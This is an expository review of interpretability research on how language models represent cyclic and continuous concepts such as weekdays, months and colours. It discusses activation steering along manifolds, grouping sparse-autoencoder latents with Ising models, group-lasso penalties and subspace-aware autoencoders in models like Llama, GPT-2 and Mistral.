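Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its output, often by adding a multiple of one decoder direction. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with a single latent often works badly because it pushes the activation off a curved manifold instead of along it.

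The idealised weekday ring shows how this could happen. Suppose the ring has a radius of 1, and someone adds a latent that points at Thursday to the point for Monday. At a strength of 1, the result has an angle halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday and a radius of only 0.45. At a strength of 2, the nearest day is Thursday and the radius is 1.18. At a strength of 3, the radius is 2.14 and the angle is still 12 degrees short of Thursday. How much harm this does depends on the model. When Engels and colleagues moved points inside and outside the ring in Mistral, the model's answer depended mainly on the angle.

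Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared steering along straight and curved paths in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. They used simple addition problems about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each possible answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activations from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, along either the curve or a straight line.

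Along the curve, the model's preferred answer passed through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle unrelated words together sometimes had more probability than any single answer. To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's normal output probabilities and calculated the outputs' average distance from it along each path. A smaller distance means more natural outputs.

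| Task | Along the curve | Along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the straight path strayed 2.8 times as far. Both paths start and end at the same activations, so the difference comes from the steps in between. That difference matters for making a partial change, but much less for simply replacing Monday with Thursday.

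The curved path has an advantage in this comparison because it runs through averages of activations that already produce normal outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore also chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The paths they found followed the fitted curve better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages.

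Bhalla and colleagues similarly steered from one average to the next. As they moved the model along the temperature manifold, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly. Both experiments support the idea that the model uses the curve. Neither involved adding a single latent, so they support the explanation for poor single-latent steering only indirectly.

Other work on steering with autoencoders gives mixed hints. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports better steering from combinations of similar latents. This fits the idea that the similar latents are pieces of one feature, but combining near-duplicates might help for other reasons. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) finds that steering with autoencoder latents can outperform simple baselines, so the method does not always fail. That is consistent with Bhalla and colleagues'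 explanation if the latents that steer well represent features with a single direction and the ones that steer badly represent fragments of curves.

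## Regrouping latents by when they fire

Engels and colleagues grouped an autoencoder's latents by where they point, linking those with similar decoder directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that similar directions are not a reliable sign that latents share a manifold. A search by direction can miss latents that are at right angles in the same plane, or that lie on opposite sides of a ring with too few latents between them. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group latents by when they fire, and treat two latents as related if they tend to fire together or tend to exclude each other.

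### Why avoidance is informative

Suppose a sample of emails and timetables has 1,400 tokens, of which 700 name a day, 100 for each day of the week. One latent fires on all the Monday and Tuesday tokens, 200 in total. The table compares it with four others: a latent for any day name, one for Tuesday and Wednesday, one for Thursday and Friday, and one for formal writing that fires on half of the tokens of every kind.

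| Compared with the Monday–Tuesday latent | Tokens on which both fire | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Any day | 200 | 100 |
| Tuesday–Wednesday | 100 | 29 |
| Thursday–Friday | 0 | 29 |
| Formal writing | 100 | 100 |

Raw counts of how often two latents fire together can mislead unless they are compared with chance. By those counts, the formal-writing latent looks as closely related to the Monday–Tuesday latent as the Tuesday–Wednesday latent does, but it fires with the Monday–Tuesday latent exactly as often as an unrelated latent would. The Thursday–Friday latent looks unrelated because it never fires with the Monday–Tuesday latent, yet chance alone would produce about 29 coincidences. The simplest explanation is that these two latents stand for different values of one variable.

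Mutual exclusion is harder to detect in ordinary text. If two unrelated latents each fire on one token in 2,000, they fire together about once in four million tokens. Most pairs of rare latents never fire together in a smaller sample, so a count of zero doesn't show that two latents exclude each other. The method therefore needs either a lot of text or a third latent, such as one that fires on any day of the week, to pick out tokens where each of the two is likely to fire.

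### The Ising model

Bhalla and colleagues make the comparison with chance for all latents at once. They reduce each latent's activation to a value s, which is +1 if the latent is on and −1 if it is off, and fit the probability of each on/off pattern with a model that physicists devised for magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

The first sum runs over all pairs of latents and the second over single latents. The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be in the same state and negative if they tend to be in opposite states. With all other latents held fixed, switching j from off to on multiplies the odds that i is on by exp(4Jᵢⱼ). A coupling of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and a coupling of −0.5 divides them by the same factor.

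A coupling of zero means that knowing the state of j doesn't help predict i once we know the state of every other latent. Ordinary correlation doesn't control for the other latents. For example, a latent for Mondays and one for clock times might be correlated only because both tend to fire in timetables, but their coupling can be zero if a third latent marks timetables. The fields account for latents that fire on almost everything and so coincide with every other latent.

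Bhalla and colleagues choose the couplings and fields that best predict each latent's state from the states of all the others, with a penalty that limits the couplings. This avoids the sum over every possible on/off pattern that an exact fit would require. They then take the absolute values of the couplings, so that a tendency to fire together counts as much as a tendency to fire apart, and use the Louvain algorithm to look for communities of strongly linked latents. Finally, they apply PCA to each community's activations and check for a sharp drop in variance after the first few components, a sign of a low-dimensional shape.

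The signs of the couplings also indicate how the autoencoder has represented a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues expect mostly positive couplings under capture, mostly negative ones under shattering, and a mixture under dilution. They summarise a group by the average sign of its couplings, from −1 to 1. This works less well for a compact code without negative activations. Among the four compass latents on a circle, the couplings between east and west and between north and south are negative, and the other four are positive. The average sign is 0.33, which could be mistaken for dilution, and only the small size of the group would suggest otherwise.

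On data with planted manifolds, grouping latents by when they fire worked best at moderate budgets of active latents. Decoding through one community of latents at a time reproduced the shapes of all eight types of manifold. At high budgets, the latents of a single manifold split into several communities.

### Five measures on nine latents

Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways to measure how closely two latents are related in Llama 3.1 8B. They chose three manifolds (colours, days and temperature) and took the three most important latents for each. A good measure should give high values for latents in the same trio and low values for latents in different trios.

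| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine similarity | Directions | Failed to separate the trios |
| Pearson correlation | Strengths of activation | Failed to separate the trios |
| Pointwise mutual information | Joint firing, relative to chance | Not among the clearest |
| Conditional co-activation | How often one latent fires when the other does | Clear separation |
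| Ising coupling | Joint firing or avoidance, given all other latents | Clear separation |

This is a very small test. Nine latents form 36 pairs, only nine of them within a trio, and Bhalla and colleagues judged the five grids of values by eye. The choice of latents may also have put decoder similarity at a disadvantage. Their usual selection procedure, also used for restricted R², rarely picks two latents that point almost the same way, and those are the pairs a search by direction would find.

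The Ising model did no better than conditional co-activation, which is much simpler to compute. This suggests that the latents within each trio often fired together. In a fully shattered manifold, they would never fire together, and only a measure that counts their failure to do so could link them. The test therefore supports grouping latents by when they fire rather than by direction, but gives no reason to prefer the Ising model. The result also fits poorly with that of Engels and colleagues, who tried grouping latents by Jaccard similarity and found nothing interesting.

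### What the search found in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues ran a search without choosing concepts in advance, applying the Ising method to a BatchTopK autoencoder with 32,768 latents and an average of 64 active. That many latents form about 537 million pairs. The search recovered communities for temperature, colour and political bias, all of which they already knew from labelled prompts. They don't list the days of the week among the recovered manifolds.

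Bhalla and colleagues' search also found a manifold they had not been looking for. Position along it reflects how much measurement error and imprecision a scientific text describes. A discovery like this would justify the method, since few people would have thought to write prompts to find such a manifold. The researchers present the method as a source of hypotheses, and they did not test whether Llama uses this manifold.

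They also warn that regrouping after training is unreliable. Many latents respond to several things at once, which makes their firing patterns harder to separate, and a grouping can only be as good as the tiling it is based on. Capture and shattering both produce clearly defined communities, but dilution does not. They found most of Llama's manifolds diluted, so the method is weakest where researchers most need it. Bhalla and colleagues call it a workaround until someone builds autoencoders that learn whole shapes.

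There are several ways to draw a group's shape once the group is known. At least for the small groups of days and colours, projecting the model's full activations onto the space spanned by three decoder directions gave the most faithful picture. Using the three latents' own activations as coordinates gave a less faithful one.

### Is the circle or the latent the real unit?

Regrouping assumes that the latents are pieces of something larger. Whether they are depends on what an explanation of a network has to include. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* gives a test. Suppose someone has a perfect autoencoder and describes the activations to a colleague by listing 100 million features in plain words and saying that each has its own direction, which can be almost anything as long as the directions are nearly perpendicular. Could the colleague build an equivalent set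 of activations from this description? Mendel argues that the colleague could not, because the new version would have seven weekday features but would not arrange them in a ring. Handing over the decoder directions would not count, because nobody understands what such a large table of numbers contains.

Mendel thinks the missing structure goes well beyond circles. Two-dimensional maps of decoder directions show rich patterns, but they should look random if the list of features contained everything important. He also thinks a future theory will quite likely replace superposition rather than add to it. Suppose sentences lay in a space where distance measured difference in meaning. Sentences about boats would form a cluster, and a method that finds clusters would work well even though the space was not built from clusters. Autoencoders might succeed for a similar reason.

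Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the opposite view. They assume that every representation is a sum of a few one-dimensional features, each either absent or present with some positive strength. They prove that, under certain conditions, only one efficient dictionary of such features exists, and that larger autoencoders recover more of it, starting with the most common features. They tested this on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in their 4,096-latent autoencoders had a close match in every larger autoencoder they trained, up to 131,072 latents. One would expect less stability if most latents were arbitrary pieces of manifolds. But the figure covers whole dictionaries, so it does not show whether latents for ordered concepts are among the stable ones.

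The uniqueness proof does not cover weekdays, because it requires that any small set of features can occur together, and a token that names Monday does not also name Thursday. The proof excludes the east and west latents of a circle for the same reason. Another theorem allows a general feature with mutually exclusive special cases, which would suit a "weekday" feature with one case per day. Peng and colleagues prove this theorem for two cases and say that it extends to more. In that setting, however, the theory determines when the latents fire but does not fully determine their directions, and Mendel's argument is about the directions.

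### Rebuilding the shapes from activations alone

In response to the evidence for manifolds, Peng and colleagues tried to reproduce two of these manifolds without using decoder directions. They used their largest autoencoder for Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model whose vectors have 3,072 numbers.

For dates, they embedded all 366 strings from "January 1" to "December 31", ran them through the autoencoder, and applied PCA to the activations of only the twelve latents related to months. For colours, they started with 765 distinct hex codes, the six-character codes that web pages use, kept the 374 most vivid, and applied PCA to the activations of eight colour latents. In both cases the plot resembled the one from the full embeddings. The colour latents also fired on colour words in several languages and on paintings, so they were not tied to hex codes.

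Each latent has its own column, and PCA treats the columns as perpendicular, so any shape in these plots must come from how the latents fire. Peng and colleagues conclude that manifolds are compatible with one-dimensional features.

They selected the latents and filtered the colours by exploring the data, and compared the shapes by eye. They also did not test weekdays or change the embeddings to see what effect the latents have. Even if we accept the result in full, it fits both views. Suppose seven latents each fired on one day only. The seven days would be equally far apart, and PCA would find no ring. If each latent also fired at half strength on the two neighbouring days, PCA would put the days in calendar order around a ring containing 81% of the variance. An ordered ring of dates therefore depends on latents that also fire partially on neighbouring months. Someone who believes in atomic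 features can call this a correlation between twelve features. Bhalla and colleagues would call it tiling, and they found the same kind of overlapping responses to years in Llama.

### A ring from word counts

The order of the months may come from how often their names appear together in text. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of 1.6 million passages from Wikipedia. They trained a small autoencoder, with no sparsity penalty, to compress each list of yes-or-no entries into 1,000 numbers and then reconstruct it. The months formed a ring in the learned directions, although the data contained nothing about the calendar except which words appeared together. January appears more often with December and February than with August. When there are fewer dimensions than words, giving words that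 often appear together similar directions improves reconstruction, because each word then helps to reconstruct the other.

"Christmas" and "summer" also lined up with the months in which they occur, so word counts could explain why "winter" is between December and January on Mistral's ring. That explanation would also weaken Mendel's objection. He allows that a more careful version of superposition might specify the correlations between features, and here the correlations produce the order.

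Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which mark whether something is there, from value-coding features, which hold a quantity such as an angle or a coordinate. They tell them apart by checking whether the arrangement matches how often the items occur together. If it does, a ring may only be an efficient way to store separate items. If a ring appears without such correlation, the network probably computes with the values. In a network trained on modular addition, where the numbers were uncorrelated, accuracy was 94% when only the sine and cosine values were kept and 3% when they were removed.

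Weekdays and months are hard cases for this test because they are correlated in text and also useful for calendar arithmetic. In the word-count autoencoder, the ring of months vanished when the compressed space was large enough to give the months separate, nearly perpendicular directions. Compression would be a weaker explanation for a ring that persisted in a language model with ample room for separate directions, but nobody can easily tell how much room a language model has.

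### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Another way to tell a circle from seven separate features is to test whether a point halfway between two days, such as Monday and Tuesday, means something, as it should on a true circle. Engels and colleagues thought it did, because phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this directly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that the weekdays are seven discrete states arranged in a circle.

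Gupta and colleagues fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved the model along it in equal steps. At layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, like a staircase. The regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from each day. Wurgaft and colleagues had seen smooth changes along a similar curve, but they intervened at layer 28, where little computation remains before the output. Gupta and colleagues also found the staircase with Wurgaft and colleagues' prompts when they intervened at an early layer.

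They then looked for something that might occupy the gaps. They tested time of day with sentences that combined 22 clock times with every weekday. Late hours shifted a day towards the next one by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane. Moving the day halfway to its neighbour changed the model's prediction of a train's hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large move outside the plane, in the direction that separates late from early hours, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

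Uncertainty about the day didn't fill the gaps in the ring either. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations moved towards the centre of the ring as the two days became equally likely, but stayed in line with one day or the other. In almost 50,000 excerpts from web pages, the activations for each day were widely scattered. Gupta and colleagues replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. Most of the scatter disappeared, leaving seven distinct clusters, because context had moved the whole ring without turning it.

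The staircase is the weakest part of this evidence. Weekday words in the model's output account for much of it, though not all, and researchers have not yet established that low sensitivity is a sign that a model normally uses a region. The results on time, uncertainty and web text do not depend on that assumption, and they make it unlikely that Llama uses the weekday ring as a continuous scale of time.

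Mendel's objection stands even if the gaps between the seven clusters are empty. The clusters are still in calendar order, and a list of seven latents would describe which day is present but omit that order. The experiments with calendar arithmetic don't show whether the model reads an angle or recognises one of seven states, because replacing Monday's point with Friday's should change the answer in either case. Gupta and colleagues also cite work by Feucht and colleagues in which a model represented cyclic concepts in a circle but did not use that circle for the computation.

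If the activations lie near seven spokes, one for each day of the week, then one latent per day is a sensible description and doesn't count as fragmentation. Only latents beyond those seven, or latents that fire on more than one day, are clearly surplus. The 77 latents that fire on month names in Mistral would still be far more than twelve months need. This reasoning doesn't apply to the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the count has far more values than latents. Colour would be a good next case, since there are real shades between red and orange and both sides have already studied it. Gupta and colleagues leave that test to future work.

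## Penalising latents in groups

Clustering after training can only regroup the latents that training has produced. Another approach is to change the sparsity penalty so that the autoencoder is less likely to split a circle during training. Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann tried this in 2024 as a follow-up to the paper in which Engels and colleagues found the weekday circles. Engels reported in *Negative Results on Group SAEs* (2025) that the new penalty partly worked on planted circles but gave no clear advantage on GPT-2.

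### The group penalty

The L1 penalty adds up the activations of individual latents. The group penalty assigns the latents to groups, takes the L2 norm of each group's activations (the square root of the sum of their squares) and adds up the norms:

S(z) = Σ over groups g of √( Σ zᵢ² over the latents i in g )

The penalty on two latents with activations of 3 and 4 is √(9 + 16) = 5 if they share a group and 3 + 4 = 7 if they don't. If only one latent in a group fires, the penalty is the same as under L1. The autoencoder can therefore lower its loss by grouping latents that often fire together.

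Penalising the norm of a group's activations suits a circle. Suppose that activations can be negative and that a group of two latents has perpendicular decoder directions in the circle's plane. By Pythagoras, the norm of the two activations is the distance of the reconstructed point from the centre, so the penalty is 1 everywhere on a circle of radius 1. The L1 penalty rises from 1 on the axes to 1.41 halfway between them, which is why adding a third direction lowers the loss under L1. With the loss used earlier for L1 and λ = 0.1, the group's loss is 0.095 at every point, which L1 only approaches as directions are added.

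According to *Group Lasso with Overlaps* (2011), Yuan and Lin proposed this penalty in 2006 as the group lasso, a statistical method for selecting variables in predefined groups. *Group Sparse Coding* (Bengio, Pereira and colleagues, 2009) applied it to images, with groups based on the image or its class. In *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) group a latent's activations on a picture and on the matching text, so that both inputs use the same latents. In all these cases the researchers know the groups in advance, but nobody has a list of groups for the features of a language model.

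### Flat autoencoders on 1,600 ellipses

Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann began with planted data. They drew two random vectors a and b of length one in a 200-dimensional space for each of 1,600 features, whose values were the points

a cos θ + b sin θ

This is an ellipse rather than a circle because random vectors are not exactly perpendicular. In 200 dimensions the cosine between two of them is typically about 0.07, so the long axis is only about 7% longer than the short one. Each ellipse had a 1% chance of being present in a given activation, and about 16 were present on average. The activation was the sum of one random point from each ellipse present.

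The 1,600 planes have 3,200 dimensions in total, sixteen times as many as the space has. This is much more crowded than the planted data of Bhalla and colleagues. The nearly constant radius also makes tiling more likely, as Michaud and colleagues found.

They first trained two flat autoencoders, with 12,800 and 25,600 latents, or 8 and 16 per ellipse. Both found the planes. A decoder direction counted as matching a plane if it lost less than 1% of its length when projected onto the plane, which means the direction lies within about 8 degrees of the plane. A random direction would typically keep only about a tenth of its length, so the match was not luck. L0 was close to the best possible value, but the autoencoders recovered only about half the variance.

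Both autoencoders had more than the four latents per plane that a compact code needs, and the larger one used about twice as many directions per plane as the smaller. The data contained only ellipses, so spare latents had no rarer features to represent. The result therefore shows that a flat autoencoder will use spare latents to split circles, but not whether it would still do so if that meant representing other features less well.

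### Groups of two

Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann then trained autoencoders with the group penalty and groups of two latents. In the first attempt, both latents in a group lay in the plane of the same ellipse, as intended, but they were copies of each other.

The penalty itself encourages this duplication. Suppose a latent with an activation of 1 represents some point. If two identical latents in the same group replace it with activations of ½ each, the reconstruction stays the same and the penalty falls from 1 to √(¼ + ¼) = 0.71. An L1 penalty would be 1 in both cases. Mairal's *Recent Advances in Structured Sparse Models* lists the group norm's failure to promote sparsity inside a group as a drawback. With duplicates, the norm actually discourages sparsity, because it is lowest when the activation is spread evenly over all the copies. A pair of duplicates then behaves like one ordinary latent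 with a smaller penalty, and the autoencoder tiles its circles much as a flat autoencoder does.

They removed the duplication by adding a loss term that penalises any positive dot product between the two decoder directions in each group. The dot product equals the cosine similarity if both directions have length one. Training with this term made the directions in each group perpendicular.

The autoencoder still assigned several groups to each plane, and they never really solved this. This may be partly because the activations could not be negative, so two perpendicular latents could reach only the quarter of the plane between them. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a ReLU restricts a group to a cone instead of its full subspace. A circle therefore needs at least two groups of two, for example east with north and west with south. A point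 in the north-west then uses one latent from each group, so grouping does not reduce its penalty. The table gives the penalty for reconstructing a circle of radius 1 exactly.

| Latents in the plane | Total | Lowest penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular pairs | 4 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Four perpendicular pairs, one for each quarter | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Four pairs of duplicates, at the compass points | 8 | 0.71 | 1 |
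| Eight pairs of duplicates, evenly spaced | 16 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The duplicates in the last two rows have a lower penalty than any perpendicular arrangement, so the extra loss term was necessary. Even with that term, four groups per plane have a lower penalty than two, although two are enough to reconstruct every point. More than four perpendicular pairs would not lower the penalty further. Engels doesn't report how many groups each plane received, so this calculation may not account for all the groups.

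Allowing activations of either sign removes this obstacle. Fel and colleagues later did this with the same penalty and recovered planted manifolds well, though their data had only four features present at a time.

### Why training cannot repair a bad grouping

In another test on synthetic data, Engels shuffled the latents of a trained group autoencoder into the wrong groups and resumed training. The further training did not restore the correct grouping, even though that grouping had a lower loss.

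The gradient of the penalty explains why. If latent i belongs to group g, a small increase in its activation raises the penalty at the rate

zᵢ / √(sum of squares in g)

This rate depends only on the latents already in the group. If a latent's true partner is in another group, the penalty provides no signal about where it is. When the latent's current groupmate is inactive, the rate is exactly 1, as it is under L1. After a thorough shuffle, most groupmates are rarely active together, so the penalty is almost the same as L1 and barely favours one grouping over another. To correct the groups, two latents would have to exchange their directions, and both would reconstruct their inputs badly during the exchange.

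Engels suspects that the groups formed correctly on the planted data only because its structure was simple enough for latents to settle into the right groups from the start. He thinks this is less likely with real text.

### Months in GPT-2

Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann also trained group autoencoders on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, the layer where Engels and colleagues had found the calendar circles. They compared these autoencoders with ReLU autoencoders at the same sparsity. The group autoencoders explained slightly more of the variance, and GPT-2 predicted text slightly better when their reconstructions replaced its activations.

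Engels is not sure that this improvement is desirable or even expected. The better reconstruction may come from weaker shrinkage. If the loss uses half the squared error and two perpendicular latents fire together, L1 lowers each activation by λ, so the reconstruction is off by 1.41λ. The group penalty shortens their combined vector by λ, so the reconstruction is off by only λ. Grouping latents could therefore improve reconstruction even if the groups did not correspond to real features.

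The evidence about the groups themselves is also ambiguous. In many groups, the two latents had a very high Jaccard similarity, meaning they fired on nearly the same tokens. They could be two axes of one feature or duplicates. The highest similarities between decoder directions were lower than in the ReLU autoencoders, which suggests less splitting, but there was also a lot of duplication. When Engels plotted the planes of individual groups, some were fairly interpretable, but he saw no very interesting multidimensional structure. He thought clustering the latents of an ordinary autoencoder would probably have found the same examples.

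In a more specific test, Engels collected sentences from the Pile, a large collection of text, that ended in the name of a month, and picked the 25 latents that responded most. He then rebuilt the activations from those latents alone. The rebuilt activations formed a ring on the third and fourth principal components with both the group autoencoder and the ordinary one.

The latents behaved differently, however. In the ordinary autoencoder, most fired on a single month, and their directions pointed at the clusters for individual months. In the group autoencoder, many fired on several neighbouring months. Engels suggests that these latents may have been learning the plane instead of the separate months. But the penalty directly favours latents in the same group firing together, so they could also fire on more months without describing the plane compactly. In Bhalla and colleagues' terms, the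 change looks more like a step from shattering towards dilution than like capture.

About half of the 25 latents had their group partner among the other 24, far more than chance would produce. Even in a dictionary of only 1,000 latents, a random partner would be among them about 2% of the time. The grouping was therefore partly right, but the ring was still split across about 19 groups: about six complete pairs, plus 13 or so latents that each came from a different group. Two groups of two could span the plane. Engels reports that both kinds of autoencoder needed many latents for the weekday and month planes.

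They also tried the group approach with TopK autoencoders and with gated ones, which use separate computations for whether a latent fires and how strongly. Neither improved reconstruction in the same way, and TopK worked especially badly. They did not pursue either very far. Dalili and Mahdavi later dropped the penalty on activations and selected whole blocks by their norm.

### Groups of unknown size and membership

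Fixed groups of two are an arbitrary choice. Some features need more than two dimensions, and most may need only one and belong in no group. A latent may also belong to several groups. The weekdays in GPT-2 vary along axes other than the two that contain the ring, and Engels asks whether each shape they form should have its own weekday latents or share them with the other shapes. The ordinary group lasso does not allow sharing because its groups do not overlap, but statisticians have since developed versions that do.

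Engels lists several ways to let an autoencoder find its own groups. The simplest is to periodically reassign the groups by Jaccard similarity. He thought this was worth trying, but his team never did.

Rosenblum, Zelnik-Manor and Eldar (2010) describe a close precedent from signal processing in *Dictionary Optimization for Block-Sparse Representations*. They start with every decoder direction in its own block and find a sparse code for each signal. They then repeatedly merge the two blocks that are active together on the most signals, until any further merger would exceed a maximum block size. Next they refit the directions one block at a time and repeat the grouping with the improved dictionary, so that later rounds can correct earlier mistakes. This avoids the trap in the shuffling test because latents can change groups without changing direction. On synthetic data the method detected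 most of the blocks, while a method without blocks often failed to recover them.

This method would need changes to work on a ReLU autoencoder. Rosenblum and colleagues allow negative coefficients, but a ReLU autoencoder doesn't. Its latents for east and west never fire together, so the method would have no basis for merging them. The method also doesn't solve the problem of size. It keeps merging blocks up to the limit even if they have nothing in common, so one-dimensional features would end up in groups too. *Correlation and Class Based Block Formation for Improved Structured Dictionary Learning* (2017), a later variant, groups directions by their correlation instead of by shared activity. Like clustering by decoder similarity, it would miss perpendicular pairs.

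Brinkmann's idea was to group latents by their order, counting each unbroken run of active latents on an input as one group. If latents 5, 6, 7 and 9 fired, the first three would form a group and latent 9 would be on its own. Groups could have any size. Engels believes that Brinkmann tried this and did not find it especially promising. Engels also lists a softer version, which would replace the strict runs with an affinity between latents that decreases with their distance in the order.

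Engels worked on a learned "group space", in which every latent has a position on a line or in a plane and nearby latents count as a group. Training would adjust these positions along with the other parameters. Some force has to push latents apart, or they would all collapse into one group. Computing that force can take a lot of compute, because every active latent has to be compared with the whole dictionary. On a line, it's easy to find near neighbours and repel only those, but then latents have difficulty moving past one another.

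Engels tested the idea without an autoencoder, on sets of items that belonged together. The loss pulled the members of a set to within a distance of 0.1 and pushed all other items at least 1 away. With 100 items in a plane and only one pair present at a time, the method found the pairs. He then let every pair appear independently with a probability of 10%, so an item always appeared with its partner but also appeared with any other given item 10% of the time by chance. The method still found the pairs, but these chance co-occurrences pulled the groups towards one another, and the points as a whole formed a ring. The pairs had no order, so the ring came entirely from the forces in the loss. Activations in a language model also combine many unrelated features, so a loss would face the same problem there unless it corrected for chance, as the Ising model does.

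### Measuring success

Engels doubts that the project had a clear enough target. Two latents with related meanings in the same group could be the axes of one multidimensional feature or two one-dimensional features that tend to occur together. The answer is known for the calendar circles, but there are only a few of them. It is also known for planted data, but doing well there is weak evidence about text if the groups form only because the data are simple.

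The comparisons were also limited. The detailed results compare group autoencoders with ReLU autoencoders, which Engels already considered far from the best available. He names Matryoshka autoencoders and various kinds of clustering as baselines that a group autoencoder might not outperform, but reports no measured comparison with either.

Engels's broadest worry is that a dictionary may be the wrong tool for finding manifolds, because there could be many more manifolds than concepts. He gives the example of a language model's embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent its tokens at the input. An autoencoder with one latent per token could reconstruct every embedding perfectly with a single active latent. But the embeddings probably form far more multidimensional structures than there are tokens, and this reconstruction would reveal none of them, not even the rough circle that the days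 of the week already form. He thinks the solution may have to come from studying circuits, the computations that use the features, which was the part of the project that interested Riggs most.

After about three months of work, Engels would not recommend the direction to anyone without a specific intuition about where to find a better idea. A commenter on the post had tried group sparsity to learn hierarchies of features instead, and had also struggled to make it work on toy data. The commenter still expected something to come of it, because researchers understand group sparsity well in classical sparse coding.

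## Selecting whole subspaces in language models

An autoencoder with a group penalty can lower its loss by filling a group with duplicates. Dalili and Mahdavi's 2026 Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders (SASA) don't penalize activations, but switch whole blocks of decoder directions on or off and limit how many blocks can be on at once. Dalili and Mahdavi designed SASA to avoid the covering cost and the L1 incentive they had proved for flat autoencoders. They trained SASA on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the two models in which Engels and colleagues had found calendar circles.

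### From activation to reconstruction

The encoder multiplies an activation x by a matrix E and cuts the resulting list of numbers into K blocks of r numbers each. Block k is pₖ = Eₖx. There is no ReLU, so the numbers can be negative. The autoencoder then computes the norm of each block, ‖pₖ‖, and selects the s blocks with the largest norms. Every number in a selected block passes through unchanged, and all other numbers become zero. The decoder adds up what remains:

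x̂ = sum of Dₖpₖ over the s selected blocks

The columns of Dₖ are the r decoder directions of block k. The main GPT-2 version has 4,096 blocks of six directions each, or 24,576 directions in total. It selects 20 blocks per token, so 120 directions are active.

Suppose a block contains two perpendicular directions in the plane of the weekday ring, with Monday at (1, 0) and Thursday at about (−0.90, 0.43). Both have a norm of 1, so the selection rule treats them alike, and one block can represent all seven days. The norm measures how strongly the feature is present, and the position within the block gives its value. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) explains why a block's coordinates have to switch on together. If each could be selected separately, the norm would no longer measure the presence of one feature, and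 the block would break up into ordinary latents. Fel and colleagues point out that the rule selects a subspace without favouring any axes in it, because rotating the axes inside a block doesn't change its norm.

Features have different dimensions, but all blocks have the same width. To let a block use fewer dimensions than it has, Dalili and Mahdavi add a penalty to the average squared error:

average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of ‖DₖEₖ‖∗ over all blocks)

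The matrix DₖEₖ maps an activation directly to block k's contribution. Its singular values measure how strongly it transmits each of up to r perpendicular directions, and the nuclear norm ‖·‖∗ is their sum. Penalizing this sum pushes weak dimensions to zero, much as L1 pushes weak latents to zero. In the simplest case, the penalty scales each axis of the block's input by 1 − λ/(2v), where v is the average squared size of the input along that axis, counted as zero when the block is off. If v is below λ/2, the penalty removes the axis.

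The nuclear-norm penalty depends only on the weights, whereas the group penalty grows with the norm of each active group and so shrinks activations on every input. Duplicates also lose their advantage, because their lower norm, which reduced the group penalty, now makes the block less likely to be chosen unless the encoder compensates with larger weights. And because a block's numbers can be negative, one block can cover a whole plane, which required at least two groups in Engels's version.

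### When one block is the best solution

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that a SASA has its lowest loss when it keeps a feature in one block, under these conditions:

- The data contain a single feature, whose values are spread uniformly over a sphere of radius t in a subspace of d dimensions (two or more).
- The autoencoder selects one block per input.
- The block width r is at least d.
- The penalty λ is greater than zero and less than t²/d.

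Every solution with the lowest possible loss then sends almost every value to the same block, whose reconstructions span exactly the feature's subspace. The reconstruction shrinks by a factor of 1 − λd/(2t²).

On a circle of radius 1 with λ = 0.1, the factor is 0.9 and the loss is 0.19. If the autoencoder instead splits the circle, with one block for points closer to the east–west axis and another for points closer to the north–south axis, the points in each part still vary in both directions. Each block therefore has to transmit both, and the penalty covers four singular values instead of two. With the best possible blocks for this split, the loss is about 0.33. The proof extends this reasoning to every way of dividing the sphere, because any part with a positive probability varies in all d directions. The result depends on the penalty, because if λ were zero, two blocks that both spanned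 the plane could divide the circle between them without increasing the loss.

The theorem describes the best possible solution, which training may not reach. It also leaves out superposition. With several features in one activation, the encoder has to select several correct blocks at once, and the other features affect each block's norm. The classical guarantee for overlapping subspaces applies to a search procedure that is given the subspaces. A SASA replaces that search with a single pass through a learned encoder, and Dalili and Mahdavi leave open whether this encoder selects the right blocks.

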